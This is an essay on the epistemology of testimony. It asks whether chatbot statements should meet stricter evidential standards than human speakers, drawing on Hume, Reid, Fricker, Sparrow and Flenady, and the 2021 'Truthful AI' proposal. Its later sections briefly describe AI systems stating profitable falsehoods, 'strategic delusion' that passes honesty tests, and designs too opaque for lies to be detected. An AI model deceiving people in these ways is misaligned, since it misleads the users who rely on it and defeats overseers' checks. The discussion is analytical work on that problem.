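# Should machine assertions meet higher evidential standards than human testimony?

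## Testimony, assertion and the meanings of a higher standard

Philosophers use "testimony" to mean telling someone that something is so and offering one's word as a reason to believe it. Courtroom evidence is only a small part of it. Robin Hill, a lecturer in computer science, gives two ordinary examples in Communications of the ACM. People know their birthdays because their parents told them, and they know the way to a restaurant because a man on the corner told them. Chatbots now tell people things too, which raises the question of whether a machine should have to offer more evidence for what it says than a person would.

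An evidential standard is how much evidence a speaker must have, or must show, before a statement is acceptable. The standard is asymmetric if it differs for a machine and a human making the same statement. To judge whether an asymmetric standard is fair, we first need to know what people owe each other when they tell someone something, which philosophers have argued about since the eighteenth century.

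Suppose a traveller reaches a station late in the evening and wants to know whether she can still get home. A passer-by, the clerk at the ticket window or a chatbot on her phone might tell her, "The last train leaves at 23:40." In each case, a mistake would mean the same long taxi ride or night in a hotel.

### Why so much rests on other people's word

Hardly anyone has watched blood circulate or surveyed a coastline, so people believe what they do about such things because somebody told them. Gelfert (2018) reports in *Testimony* that most philosophers, whatever their camp, think testimony may be the only way to get anything like the range of knowledge people think they have. The philosopher C. A. J. Coady, quoted in Diller's *Refining Reid's Principle of Credulity* (2010), points out that "Jones told me" can be just as good a reply to "How do you know that?" as "I saw it".

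But Jones may be lying or mistaken, and the person who asked usually can't check. If the traveller had the timetable in front of her, she wouldn't need the passer-by. So what entitles her to believe him?

### Hume, Reid and Fricker on trusting a speaker

David Hume argued in *Of Miracles* (1748) that trust in testimony rests on experience. He saw nothing in the nature of words that ties them to facts. People believe witnesses because they have found that reports usually match the facts, and this happens because people generally have fairly good memories, are inclined to tell the truth, and feel shame when caught in a falsehood. Without these traits, Hume thought, human testimony would deserve no confidence at all. Trust should therefore depend on how reliable testimony has proved, and it should fall when witnesses contradict each other, have an interest in what they affirm, hesitate, or insist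 too violently.

This family of views is now called reductionism because it reduces the justification for believing testimony to perception, memory and inference. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony*, reductionists hold that a hearer needs positive reasons to think the speaker reliable, and that those reasons must not ultimately rest on testimony. That last condition is hard to meet for the claim that people generally tell the truth. If I check Alice's reliability by asking Bill, and Bill's by asking Carly, I eventually have to return to Alice or find a fourth person. I also don't have time, and nor does anyone else, to personally confirm a fair sample of claims about history and medicine. A single reliability score for all human talk seems odd too, since the same friend can be reliable about their own taste in music and unreliable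 about politics.

Thomas Reid, in *The Philosophy of Reid*, treated trust in testimony as the default. Writing in 1764, he held that people naturally have two dispositions that fit together: a propensity to speak the truth, which he called the principle of veracity, and a disposition to believe what others say, which he called the principle of credulity. He thought even the greatest liars tell the truth a hundred times for each lie. His best argument is that if trust came from reasoning and experience, it would grow as children grow, but it is strongest in small children and experience reduces it. He also argued that without this natural trust, most people "would be unable to find reasons for believing the thousandth part" of what they hear.

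Anti-reductionists today keep Reid's default, with or without his theology: a hearer may believe what a speaker says unless she has reason to think it false or unlikely. Critics usually object that this permits gullibility. In one counterexample from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a reader comes across a report by an anonymous blogger on an arbitrary website. In another, visiting aliens drop a notebook, apparently written in English, which records that tigers have eaten some of their friends. The reader has no evidence for or against either report, and believing them seems irrational.

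Elizabeth Fricker (1994), in *Against Gullibility*, takes a position between the two. She gives up on justifying testimony as a whole and asks only whether a particular hearer can have grounds for trusting a particular speaker about a particular utterance. A trustworthy speaker is sincere and competent, and she is competent about a claim if it would be true were she to make it sincerely on that occasion. Hearers have no blanket right to trust and must always monitor the speaker for signs of trouble, although Fricker thinks most people do this without noticing and doesn't require a deliberate check before they accept routine claims such as the time of day.

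Fricker allows some defaults within that monitoring. A hearer may assume that a speaker is sincere unless something suggests otherwise, but may assume competence only on matters that ordinary people nearly always get right, such as their own names, what they had for breakfast or what is in front of them. On other subjects, the hearer needs to know something about the particular speaker. Fricker adds that people are less ready to believe a speaker without checking credentials when a mistake would matter a great deal.

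Train times are hard to place in this scheme. A passer-by who has just looked at the departure board is reporting an everyday perception, so the default covers him. If he is remembering last winter's timetable, it probably doesn't, and the traveller can't tell which he is doing unless she asks. The clerk is an easier case because his job is evidence that he knows the times.

Fricker rests her defaults on contingent facts about people: nearly all utterances that seem sincere are sincere, and normal people are nearly always right about everyday things. Someone would have to establish the corresponding facts about a chatbot, even though its sentences look the same as a person's. Hume's argument has a similar implication, since the record he relies on is a record of human witnesses. Even Reid's view gives less support for trusting a chatbot than one might expect, because the credulity he describes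 is the counterpart of a human propensity to tell the truth. There is therefore some case for treating a chatbot as a speaker without a track record, even before settling whether a machine can testify at all, which philosophers dispute. But this is a case for getting evidence about the machine, and a good record would answer it.

One weak point in Fricker's view is that people may be poor at telling when a particular piece of testimony is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites work in social psychology suggesting that they are, though other researchers dispute this. If that work is right, the traveller's monitoring does little for her, and her main protection is that passers-by have no reason to lie about trains. Critics also raise the case of a visitor who has just arrived in a foreign country and gets directions to her hotel from a stranger. She knows almost nothing about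 him, yet she seems justified in believing him. Fricker's defenders reply that she can learn more from the setting than the critics allow.

### What a speaker must have before asserting something

Reductionists and their opponents argue about the hearer. A second literature concerns what a speaker must have before making an assertion, that is, putting a statement forward as true. The rules below apply primarily to people, because it is disputed whether machine output counts as assertion.

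Timothy Williamson's answer, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Knowledge Norms* formulates it, is that one must assert that p only if one knows that p. The evidence comes from how people talk. It is fair to ask the passer-by "How do you know?" even though he never said he knew, and pointing that out doesn't answer the question. He can only retreat to the weaker statement "I think it's 23:40". Likewise, "Dogs bark, but I don't know that they do" sounds absurd, although it could be true.

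Many people find it improper to say flatly, before a lottery is drawn, that a particular ticket will lose, however large the lottery. Williamson argues that this is because nobody knows it will lose, despite the odds. If he is right, a very high chance of being correct is not enough for a flat assertion.

Jennifer Lackey requires only that it be reasonable for the speaker to believe what she asserts, whether or not she does believe it. In one of her examples, a creationist schoolteacher named Stella has read the textbooks on evolution but rejects them for religious reasons. She still tells her class that *Homo sapiens* evolved from *Homo erectus*. Lackey sees nothing wrong with this assertion, because Stella's evidence is good and her pupils seem to learn something from her. Under Williamson's rule, Stella should not have made it, because she can't know what she doesn't believe.

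Paul Grice's older rule is part of his general account of cooperative conversation. His maxim of quality is that speakers should try to make their contributions true, and it includes the instruction "Do not say that for which you lack adequate evidence." Grice does not specify how much evidence is adequate.

Under all three rules, a passer-by who guesses 23:40 and happens to be right shouldn't have said it. The rules differ if the railway moved the train to 23:25 that afternoon and nobody told the clerk, who reads 23:40 off his printed sheet in good faith. On Williamson's view, the clerk has broken the rule but has an excellent excuse. On Lackey's, he did nothing wrong, and Grice's submaxim on evidence gives the same result, at least if a printed company timetable counts as adequate evidence. Critics of the knowledge rule find it too strict because people can break it even when they have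 done everything anyone could ask of them. Its defenders answer that people need an excuse only if they have broken a rule.

This disagreement has practical consequences for machines. If a system repeats an honest error in an official timetable, its developer would be in breach under the first rule but not under the second. Anyone who wants to hold machines to "the human standard" has to choose between the two rules.

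Perhaps there is no single rule to choose. Sanford Goldberg has developed an account in which the required evidence depends on what the parties can reasonably take each other to believe about their needs and about the likely quality of the available information. At a station with a working departure board, the requirement would presumably be higher. An earlier version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemological Problems of Testimony* (2006) gives an example in which higher stakes also raise the requirement. After a quick look around the flat, you tell a friend that her plastic ring isn't there. She says it was diamond, not plastic. Although your evidence hasn't changed, you now say you're not sure and had better check again.

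The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Which Kind of Norm?* records that many philosophers have dropped the assumption that one norm governs all assertions. John Turri has argued for keeping the norm of assertion fixed and sorting speech into different acts, with conjecture weaker than assertion and guaranteeing stronger. Herman Cappelen goes further and denies that "assertion" picks out any real kind of act. Because philosophers disagree this much about human assertion, a critic can't just point to one agreed norm and show that chatbots fall short of it.

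The three main rules do have something in common, which is easy to miss. They concern the evidence a speaker *has*. None of them makes the passer-by show any evidence before the traveller asks for it. Mikkel Gerken's proposal comes closer, since he requires a speaker to be able to give reasons, with the adequate amount depending on context. Even that is a duty to have reasons ready, and people normally produce them only on request. (Some languages do build the source into the grammar, with forms that mark what kind of evidence the speaker has.)

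### Five things a "higher standard" can mean

Calls for machines to meet a higher standard include at least five separate demands, and a system can satisfy one while failing the others.

The simplest meaning of a higher standard is greater accuracy, so that the chatbot is right more often than a person would be. Testing this means putting many of the same questions to both, since one correct answer proves little. The philosopher Fred Dretske argued that you can't learn something from a speaker who would have said it whether or not it was true. Suppose the last train leaves at 23:40 on weekdays and 22:55 on Sundays, but the chatbot says 23:40 every day. Its answer is correct on Tuesday, but a traveller who relies on it is right only by luck.

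A sourcing duty requires a speaker to show where a claim comes from, which is separate from a duty to be right. Here the chatbot would have to link to the timetable. The answer "23:40" can be true without a link, and it can be false with one if the page is last year's or lists no such train. The link helps the traveller only if she opens it to check.

Others want disclosure, meaning that the traveller should know a machine produced the answer. She already knows this when she uses her own phone, but she may not when a voice answers from a speaker at a platform help point. Fricker's account suggests why disclosure is useful, since a hearer who takes the voice for a clerk's will apply defaults that belong to clerks. Disclosure doesn't make the answer more likely to be true.

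Requiring proof that a system is reliable before anyone relies on it is stricter than requiring accuracy, although people often confuse the two. Even a chatbot that answered questions about trains correctly 999 times in 1,000 could not be deployed under this requirement until someone had measured its accuracy. Reductionists want each hearer to have positive reasons for trusting testimony, and this requirement in effect makes the developer or a regulator collect those reasons once for everyone. That seems sensible where hearers are bad at monitoring, but it delays useful systems and demands proof that nobody asks of a passer-by.

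The fifth demand is that someone pay for errors, for example by covering the traveller's taxi if there is no 23:40 train. Among people, the penalties for error are mostly softer. Hume mentions shame, and the earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry counts reputation and sanctions among the reasons why testimony is mostly reliable, while noting that they are much less effective in large communities where speakers can stay anonymous. The same entry observes that a person who asserts something assumes responsibility for its truth. A chatbot has no money and does not worry about being wrong, so a company would have to accept responsibility for the claims its machine produces. Compensation comes too late for the traveller on the platform, but it may do more for the next traveller than a label would, since it gives the company a reason to fix the timetable data.

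These demands also fall on different people. Developers can test and improve accuracy, and whoever runs the help point can disclose what is behind the voice. A duty to cite sources leaves part of the work to the user, who has to read them.

### Which human?

All five demands compare machines with human speakers, who don't face a single standard. The standard is lowest for a stranger giving directions. The earlier Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that nobody expects him to say how he knows. If the traveller who asked him put the same question to someone else while he was still in view, he would be offended and she would be embarrassed.

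In court, by contrast, jurors do not accept a witness's word by default, and an expert witness may have to satisfy a judge about her methods before the jury hears her opinion. Advertisers get no default trust either, because audiences know that their main aim is to persuade and treat their claims with more caution.

Journalists fall in between. Readers mostly take a news report on trust, but a reporter is expected to say where a contested claim came from, and a newspaper that keeps getting things wrong damages its reputation. According to the entry, even gossip columnists would probably lose their jobs if the parts of their columns that readers can easily check were not largely accurate.

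Whether people trust testimony depends on the topic as well as the speaker. They believe a stranger about the next turning, but don't trust him in the same way when he says the nearest petrol station is three hours away or that house prices will fall next quarter.

The phrase "higher than the human standard" is incomplete unless we specify which human we mean. Suppose a chatbot must link to the current timetable whenever it gives a train time. This rule requires more than anyone asks of a passer-by, about as much as a good clerk does by turning the screen round so that the traveller can see for herself, and much less than a court would want from an expert on railway operations. The right comparison depends on the chatbot's role at the station. If the railway put it there to answer questions in place of the clerk, the traveller has a fair claim to what the clerk would have given her.

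## The argument that machines cannot testify

A clerk who tells a traveller that the last train leaves at 23:40 gives her his word. Sparrow and Flenady (2025) argue in *The Testimony Gap* that a chatbot can't do this, however good its timetable data. If they are right, machines face a higher standard even if they stop making mistakes, because they can't take responsibility for what they tell people.

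### From responsibility to testimony

The argument assumes that machines can't be morally responsible for what they do. Sparrow and Flenady call this an article of faith in AI ethics, and they quote several writers who accept it for different reasons. They themselves argue that to hold someone responsible, we must be able to imagine that person feeling remorse or suffering punishment. We tell remorse from mere irritation by bodily signs, such as faces and tones of voice, so nobody could tell whether something that looked like a filing cabinet felt remorse. They admit that this view is controversial, but the argument would work equally well with any other reason for denying that machines are responsible.

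The other premise comes from the pragmatist philosopher Robert Brandom, who treats asserting as something people do and must answer for. Someone who asserts that an object is made wholly of copper ought to accept that it conducts electricity and deny that it is aluminium, and other people may ask for her reasons. She also takes on a commitment to act accordingly. In one of Brandom's examples, a two-year-old announces that the house is on fire but does not grab a favourite toy and run. The child said the sentence without grasping what follows from it, and so can't really mean it.

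Together, the premises imply that machines can't assert anything, and so can't testify, because asserting involves a responsibility they can't bear. Sparrow and Flenady conclude that a machine's output is "evidentially worthless", giving nobody a reason for belief or action, unless a person vouches for it by accepting responsibility for the claim. They call this the testimony gap, after the better-known "responsibility gap", which arises when a machine does harm that no human could foresee or control.

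They think people overlook the testimony gap because somebody has usually vouched for the machine, so users who seem to trust a machine are really trusting whoever approved it. Dramatic cases also draw attention away from the gap. Critics of autonomous weapons tend to concentrate on the machine that fires, but a system that only told soldiers what to target would be no less troubling if the soldiers attacked those targets as a matter of routine.

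The premise about assertion is easier to attack. Marchettoni (2025), in *There Are No Aliens in the Space of Reasons*, also starts from Brandom but argues that an AI system can join the exchange of reasons if it can play the game of giving and asking for them. Chatbots can do at least some of this. They can cite a timetable to support a claim like the 23:40 one, and withdraw the claim when the traveller shows them a newer timetable. Sparrow and Flenady partly anticipate this point in a footnote. They write that ChatGPT can sometimes report that red things are coloured and not green, but that it can't stop when a light turns red, and nobody can hold it responsible if it fails to. The objection about stopping is weak, since driverless cars do stop at red lights. The rest of their reply only repeats that machines aren't responsible.

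Answering for a claim probably takes more than producing reasons for it. A clerk who keeps giving out wrong times loses credibility, which is bad for him. Löhr's *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps* quotes the philosophers Butlin and Viebahn on two earlier chatbots. They say users can mark such a system down for false answers, but this isn't bad for the system, which has no interests of its own.

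### Who can vouch for a machine

On this view, if someone disputes a machine's claim, the person who vouched for it has to justify it by giving reasons to think the machine is reliable. "The machine said so" is at best an excuse. We may also end up unfairly blaming people for output that they never endorsed or had no means of checking.

Sparrow and Flenady look to the common law for a way of living with this. A judge who departs from precedent must justify the departure to later judges, who can reject it. Similarly, they suggest, a community works out over time who may vouch for which machines. Someone who vouches for a machine will usually need some way to check that it is working. She also needs standing with the people who rely on her, which might come from a professional association or a record of sound judgement. She does not have to be able to explain the machine's inner workings, since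 having watched it perform reliably over time may be enough.

Reliability is not enough when police use a system's output to justify arrests in a minority community they have long over-policed. The people who rely on the system must also be able to question how the police use it. The community can always withdraw its permission, which is why Sparrow and Flenady say the gap can be "only plastered over".

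At the station, this might mean that a qualified railway employee tests the chatbot against the timetable, keeps the results and tells travellers they may rely on it for train times. This requirement is modest, given that the argument started from the claim that output is worthless unless someone vouches for it.

Löhr doubts that a company can vouch for everything its chatbot produces. Several philosophers treat chatbots as proxies through which people or companies speak. Löhr accepts this for shopping: if you order chocolate through Alexa and get socks, Amazon owes you an apology. But a future Alexa might adapt to its owner and be sold with a warning that it may need a year to learn. If it told you the sun was shining when it wasn't, Amazon could have neither controlled nor predicted that statement. The company would still have to answer for a defective product or racist remarks, but Löhr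 thinks it makes no sense to resent it over one wrong weather report. Yet a person who makes an assertion owes the truth to the particular person she is talking to, and nobody seems to owe that to Alexa's listener.

Löhr calls this a speech act responsibility gap. We can either broaden the notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots, which Löhr prefers, or admit that we have no words for what they are doing.

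The example relies heavily on the warning that came in the box. A railway can't predict every answer a trainee will give at the ticket window either, but it can still promise to make good his mistakes. People and companies, such as insurers, often accept responsibility for things they don't control. Löhr's argument about knowledge is stronger. The railway can know that its chatbot is usually right, but it doesn't know each thing the chatbot tells people.

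### Thermometers and parrots

A thermometer isn't responsible for anything, yet a reading of 38.2°C is a good reason to think a child has a fever. A chatbot's assertion might likewise be a good reason to believe something, even if the chatbot isn't responsible for what it says.

Sparrow and Flenady answer with another of Brandom's examples, a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. Brandom allows that a listener can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, because the two reliably go together. When a person says the same words, the listener can use *what the speaker said* as a premise, and the speaker is answerable for it. With the parrot, the listener can reason only from the fact that it squawked, and she is responsible for any wrong conclusion she draws.

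This difference is real, but by granting it Sparrow and Flenady give up their stronger conclusion. If the squawk supports an inference, it is evidence even before anyone vouches for the parrot. They can still defend a position close to Sanford Goldberg's view of instruments, which *Can Artificial Entities Assert?* (Freiman and Miller, 2020) discusses at length. Goldberg holds that a user's reliance on a thermometer is only as good as her grounds for it, such as the thermometer's track record or her reasons for trusting the manufacturer.

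How much this argument matters depends on one's view of human testimony. A reductionist wants positive reasons before believing a stranger, so she treats him and a chatbot in much the same way. The argument matters more to someone who follows Reid, because he extends default trust to people who give their word, which a chatbot cannot do.

Goldberg also points out that a thermometer's makers may vouch for its general reliability, but not for the particular reading of 38.2°C. When Penny tells Sam that the clinic is open, she vouches for that very claim. Freiman and Miller reply that people don't always vouch for what they say. In an example they take from a film, a constable on patrol wants to know how his wife is. His question reaches her through a paperboy, a woman hanging out laundry and a neighbour, and the answer, "She's fine", comes back the same way. The people in between vouch only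 for passing the message on accurately.

The wife, however, is responsible for what she said. If a chatbot reads out the current timetable, the railway is responsible in the same way. If it composes an answer from patterns in its training text, there may be nobody behind the answer who is responsible for it. *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (2026) predicts that training will preserve the general patterns of human testimony more consistently than information about who said something or what counted against it. On that account, a language model inherits "artifacts of testimonial practice, not testimonial standing".

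### The teacher who doesn't believe her own lesson

Stella, Lackey's creationist teacher, is also a problem for the transmission view of testimony, on which a speaker can't give a hearer knowledge that the speaker lacks. Stella's pupils seem to gain knowledge from her that she doesn't have.

Carter and Nickel review the replies in *On Testimony and Transmission*. Paul Faulkner says that someone earlier in the chain had the knowledge and Stella passed it on. Robert Audi objects that she would teach whatever the school required, so her word alone is too unsafe to give knowledge. If the pupils also know that the school teaches only truths, they do learn something, but not from testimony alone. Sebastian Kletzl thinks Stella's lesson is implicitly prefaced by "according to the experts", and she does know what the experts say.

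To avoid all three, Carter and Nickel imagine three devout physicists whose religion implies that a certain particle doesn't exist. One of them observes it and submits a paper to *Nature*. The other two repeat the experiment as referees and confirm the result, and Stella chooses to teach it in an elective class. Nobody in the chain believes the particle exists, but her pupils can apparently come to know that it does.

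The philosopher Billy Wheeler asks why, if testifiers need not believe what they say, machines can't testify too. Lackey herself holds that only persons can. Wheeler's point is a good answer to anyone who rules out chatbots because they have no beliefs, but it doesn't answer Sparrow and Flenady, who require testifiers to be responsible for what they say. Stella meets that requirement, since parents can complain to her, she can show them her lecture notes, and the school can discipline her.

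Ian, another of Carter and Nickel's characters, is more like a chatbot. His father, Rupert, has laryngitis and a broken internet connection, so Ian, who is eight, phones the provider and repeats its instructions without understanding them. Rupert then fixes his internet. Defenders of the transmission view can call this hearsay and deny that Ian testified, but it is hard to see what more genuine testimony would have given Rupert, except the ability to blame Ian if the instructions were wrong.

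### Whether reliability is enough

Ernest Sosa would say that Rupert lacks nothing. On Sosa's account, testimony and instruments give us knowledge in the same way, by reliably indicating the truth. People learn things from a GPS device with little idea of how it works. If this is right, a reliable chatbot can give its users knowledge whether or not anyone vouches for it, and vouching for an unreliable one doesn't help.

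Freiman and Miller object that reliability isn't built into an instrument. Even the standard second is a weighted average of several imperfect atomic clocks, and people recalibrate those that drift too far. They also claim that Sosa's account rests on a fiction because no instrument is perfectly reliable. This seems too quick. Iizuka (2024), in *Taking It Not at Face Value*, points out that anyone who reads 1:55:06 off a clock believes it is about five to two, not exactly 1:55:06, and a slightly inaccurate clock is good enough for that.

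Freiman and Miller's point about maintenance still holds, and it raises a practical problem for the traveller, who can't tell a chatbot's error rate from one answer. Unless she has used it often enough to have a record of her own, somebody has to tell her that it is reliable, and that person is giving testimony. This seems to me the best case for a voucher, and it doesn't depend on Brandom's theory of assertion.

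### Four other accounts of what chatbots do

Freiman and Miller propose a middle category, quasi-testimony. To qualify, a machine's output must be linguistic, and its makers must have designed it to seem sufficiently like human testimony to users. It must also conform to an epistemic norm that derives from, or sufficiently resembles, the norm for a person testifying in the same context. A spoken airport announcement qualifies, but an ECG trace doesn't because it isn't language.

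Some philosophers are stricter and say that a machine can assert something only if it can be insincere. A call centre's "your call is third in line" might meet this requirement, since the designers may have chosen a number to keep callers from hanging up. Freiman and Miller reject the requirement because it would exclude airport announcements that everyone would count as assertions if an employee made them.

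Freiman and Miller use the prefix "quasi" to mark four differences between machines and people. In 2020 they wrote that machine assertion isn't playful and can't easily switch contexts, and both claims have dated badly. They also say that machines lack moral worth and make different kinds of errors. For example, one payment system charged a man $81 billion for a tank of petrol, which no human cashier would have done. The difference in errors is a good reason to test machines separately, because our sense of which mistakes are likely comes from dealing with people.

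If machine assertions are quasi-testimony, they should meet roughly the same standards as human testimony. The norm comes from the human role, so a chatbot at a help point should meet about the same standard as the clerk, and its designers must ensure that it does. Users may then expect it to meet that norm, much as they would with a person. It is less clear which standard applies to a general chatbot that answers questions about trains, rashes and medieval history, since no single human role covers them all.

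Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, traces the exclusion of machines to three assumptions: a testifier must have intentions, must be open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and must be something one can trust rather than merely rely on. Freiman agrees that chatbots meet none of these conditions but thinks we can still analyse what people learn from them, because readers also learn from diaries whose authors never meant anyone to see them. Freiman proposes the category "AI-testimony" for propositions that an AI generates and delivers without direct human involvement, and that users experience much as they would a person's testimony.

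Responsibility then passes to the people and institutions behind the system. Freiman admits that so many people contribute to such systems that it is hard to say who is responsible, so the account ends up looking for the same responsible person that Sparrow and Flenady look for. It also gives users little guidance about when to believe a chatbot, because its definition requires the proposition to be true but sets no level of reliability. *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays* (2026), a Virginia Tech thesis, makes a similar complaint about coining new concepts for AI. It recommends reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, but only as a model.

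Iizuka argues that whether a chatbot is a testifier or an instrument depends on how the user treats its output. A user who takes the output at face value regards the chatbot as a testifier, while one who interprets or corrects it regards the chatbot as an instrument. People can also be regarded in either way.

If the user takes the output at face value, she depends on the chatbot's reliability and on her own ability to filter out falsehoods. Iizuka gives a simple model. Let *a* be the share of the chatbot's statements that are true, and *b* the chance that the user correctly judges whether a statement is true. By Bayes' theorem, the share of her resulting beliefs that are true is *ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)). Suppose *a* is 60% and *b* is 90%. Of 100 statements, 60 are true and 40 are false. She accepts 54 of the true ones and 4 of the false ones, so 54 of her 58 beliefs are true, or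 about 93%.

The result depends on that 90%, and Iizuka doesn't claim that real users achieve it. Machines may not give the same signs of error as people, and users who unconsciously treat a chatbot as human may look for the wrong signs. The traveller can hardly filter out wrong train times, because 23:40 and 22:55 sound equally plausible. If *b* is 50%, the formula gives 60%, the same as the chatbot alone.

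An instrument need not be accurate, but it must be stable. Someone who knows that her clock is always ten minutes fast can still use it to tell the time. Similarly, Iizuka found that ChatGPT often translated the philosophical term "defeat" with a Japanese word for losing, and a user who knows this can correct the word herself. A user who treats the chatbot as an instrument needs validation records (test results that show where it goes wrong and whether it does so consistently), and new ones whenever the developer changes the model. A user who regards the chatbot as a testifier could perhaps claim something like default trust, but only if the chatbot is reliable or she is good at filtering out its errors.

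Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, denies that chatbot output literally means anything. On the main theories of meaning, words get their meaning from speakers' intentions, from conventions that speakers follow or from the right causal links to the world, and chatbots seem to lack all of these. On Mallory's account, users aren't deluded, because they are playing a game of make-believe in which a fictional character talks to them, and they can learn about the real world by playing it. Similarly, saying that the town of Crotone is on the arch of the Italian boot tells the listener where to find it on a map, though nobody thinks that Italy is a boot.

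On Mallory's fictionalist account, we pretend that a pocket calculator answers our questions, just as we do with a chatbot. We are right to rely on the calculator's answers because they systematically match correct arithmetic. Whether to trust a particular chatbot depends on factors such as its architecture, its training data and how open it is to outside probing. Fictionalism, too, therefore gives a reason to ask for validation records. It also gives a reason to disclose that a speaker is a bot, since Mallory grants that someone who argues with a bot on Twitter, believing it is a person, isn't pretending.

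### More accuracy, or someone to answer for it

Sparrow and Flenady argue that machines can't testify because they aren't responsible for what they say. By this argument, a chatbot that has given ten million train times without a mistake hasn't testified, but a passer-by who gets them right four times out of five has. The argument therefore supports a demand that somebody have evidence about the machine and answer for relying on it, but it can't support a demand that machines be more accurate than people.

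Accuracy matters only because the person who vouches for a machine's statements needs them to be accurate enough to justify her confidence. A railway that answers for millions of such statements may well want fewer errors than a clerk makes, but that is because of the number of travellers, not because the statements come from a machine.

A machine's lack of responsibility does not exempt it from the ordinary standard either. *The Polite Liar* (2025) holds that we can judge whether a system has adequate grounds for its output without crediting it with beliefs. A chatbot that says "Your package arrives Tuesday" without access to tracking data has made an unjustified claim, as a person would have. *The Inconsistency Critique* (2026) adds that people who use AI output to form beliefs and make decisions already treat it as evidence to some degree, and should evaluate it by the same procedures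 as other testimony. Both arguments support holding machines and people to the same standard of evidence, which is compatible with also requiring that a human be responsible.

It is harder to say what that human vouches for. If tests show that the chatbot is right 999 times in 1,000, the railway can honestly vouch for that figure. But the traveller sees only "The last train leaves at 23:40" on her screen. If Williamson is right that long odds don't entitle anyone to say flatly that a lottery ticket will lose, then the test results don't entitle the railway to assert that sentence. The railway could add "according to the current timetable" to the chatbot's answer, much as Kletzl thinks Stella does silently, and link to the page. Or it could leave the sentence as it is and pay for the traveller's taxi when the chatbot is wrong.

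## The 2021 proposal for stricter truthfulness standards

To hold a railway responsible for what its chatbot tells travellers, someone has to decide which wrong answers count against it. In *Truthful AI*, Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues (2021) propose a rule for this, arguing openly that AI systems should face stricter rules about falsehood than people do, and that these rules should tighten as the systems improve. The best-known language model at the time was OpenAI's GPT-3, and few people relied on what it told them.

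### Truthfulness and honesty

Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if what it states is true, honest if it states only what it believes, and "undeluded" if all its beliefs are true. An honest and undeluded system is therefore truthful, but an honest system with false beliefs can state falsehoods. The clerk who reads 23:40 off a sheet that went out of date that afternoon is honest, but what he says is false. Stella, the creationist teacher, is truthful but not honest, because her lesson on evolution is true and she doesn't believe it.

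The proposed standard applies to statements rather than beliefs, mostly for practical reasons. Researchers have no agreed way to find out what a language model believes, or whether it believes anything. A developer who wanted a system that could lie undetected might also make it too opaque for anyone to identify its beliefs. A large system made of many AI components could also mislead people in the way a company can. When a spokesperson sincerely repeats something that her colleagues know to be false, we might say that the company has lied even though she hasn't.

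A more worrying loophole is what Evans and colleagues call strategic delusion. If training rewards a system both for honesty and for some profitable falsehood, the easiest way to earn both rewards is to believe the falsehood. A hotel-booking bot that believed every room had a sea view would pass an honesty test when it told customers so, even though the claim was false.

"Truthful AI" defines an AI "lie" as a false statement strongly selected for the speaker's benefit, with little or no selection for truth. The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive. Suppose a company trains a system to write headlines and rewards it for clicks. If false headlines attract clicks, the system will learn to write them, even though the company never asked for them and the system may have little ability to tell which headlines are false.

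### Which falsehoods are negligent

No system can avoid every falsehood, and nobody has a complete list of falsehoods to check its statements against. Evans and colleagues therefore focus on preventing negligent falsehoods, which are statements that AI systems of the time should have recognised as unacceptably likely to be false. The acceptable likelihood of falsehood depends on the subject and on how confident the statement sounds.

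An evaluator would first estimate how likely the statement was to be false, using everything known at the time of the evaluation, including facts that emerged after the statement was made. She would then ask whether an AI system could have recognised this when the statement was made, given the information it had or could easily have got. Suppose a railway moves its last train from 23:40 to 23:25 and its chatbot still says 23:40. If the new time was in the chatbot's data, the answer is negligent. If the railway forgot to update the data, it is plausibly as responsible as if it had deployed a chatbot that "knowingly" gave the wrong time. But if the chatbot had good reason to rely on an outside source that turned out to be wrong, nobody should be penalised.

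This standard is closer to Lackey's rule for human speakers than to Williamson's, because it forgives a reasonable mistake. It differs from Lackey's in that Evans and colleagues would judge what is reasonable by comparing the chatbot with other AI systems. If evaluators considered how capable the particular chatbot was, companies could escape blame by deploying weak ones. In their example, a sales bot says that its hats block almost all ultraviolet light, when they block only one kind, UVB. The claim is negligent if almost all similar systems, asked about the same hats, would have given a significantly more truthful answer or admitted that they didn't know.

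An alternative is to score each statement's accuracy from 0 to 1. The evaluators give one score, and a benchmark group of AI systems, trained to predict the evaluators' scores, gives another. A statement is negligent only if both scores fall below a set threshold. With a threshold of 0.3, for example, an answer that gets 0.05 from the evaluators and 0.1 from the benchmark is negligent. If the benchmark gives it 0.8 instead, the answer is still probably false, but it isn't negligent, because AI systems at the time couldn't have been expected to detect the error.

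The first method can fail because systems in one field may share the same faults. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, GPT-3 answered that you will have seven years of bad luck, because it had learned to imitate human writing, including its superstitions. Other language models of the time made similar mistakes, so an evaluator who compared GPT-3 only with its peers might have had to excuse an error that most adults would avoid. Evans and colleagues recognize this problem and suggest that evaluators build their own AI for comparison, though they admit this could be expensive.

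The proposed standard is stricter than the human one about motive and harm, because a negligent falsehood breaks it even if nobody meant to deceive and nobody got hurt. It can be more lenient about competence, since it requires only what AI of the time could manage. Evans and colleagues partly address this leniency by suggesting a fixed minimum for uses where falsehoods are especially harmful, regardless of what AI can currently do. If no system can meet the minimum, companies should keep AI out of that use for now.

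The proposal would also make penalties rise steeply with the severity of the falsehood. One possible formula for severity is (1 − accuracy)*ᵃ*, where a larger *a* puts more weight on the worst cases. If *a* is 1, two half-truths with an accuracy of 0.5 count as much as one flat lie with an accuracy of 0. If *a* is 4, each half-truth counts for only 0.0625, so it takes sixteen to equal the lie.

### Silence, caveats and sources

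A system can meet this standard by saying nothing, because the standard requires it to avoid stating falsehoods and almost never to reveal anything. Evans and colleagues would also like AI to be clear, informative and open about the limits of its knowledge, and to avoid misleading people with true statements. They call all this "broad truthfulness" and leave it out of the standard because it is too vague to enforce. A help-point chatbot that answered every question with "I don't know" would comply perfectly but be useless. Evans and colleagues point out that developers must also aim for usefulness.

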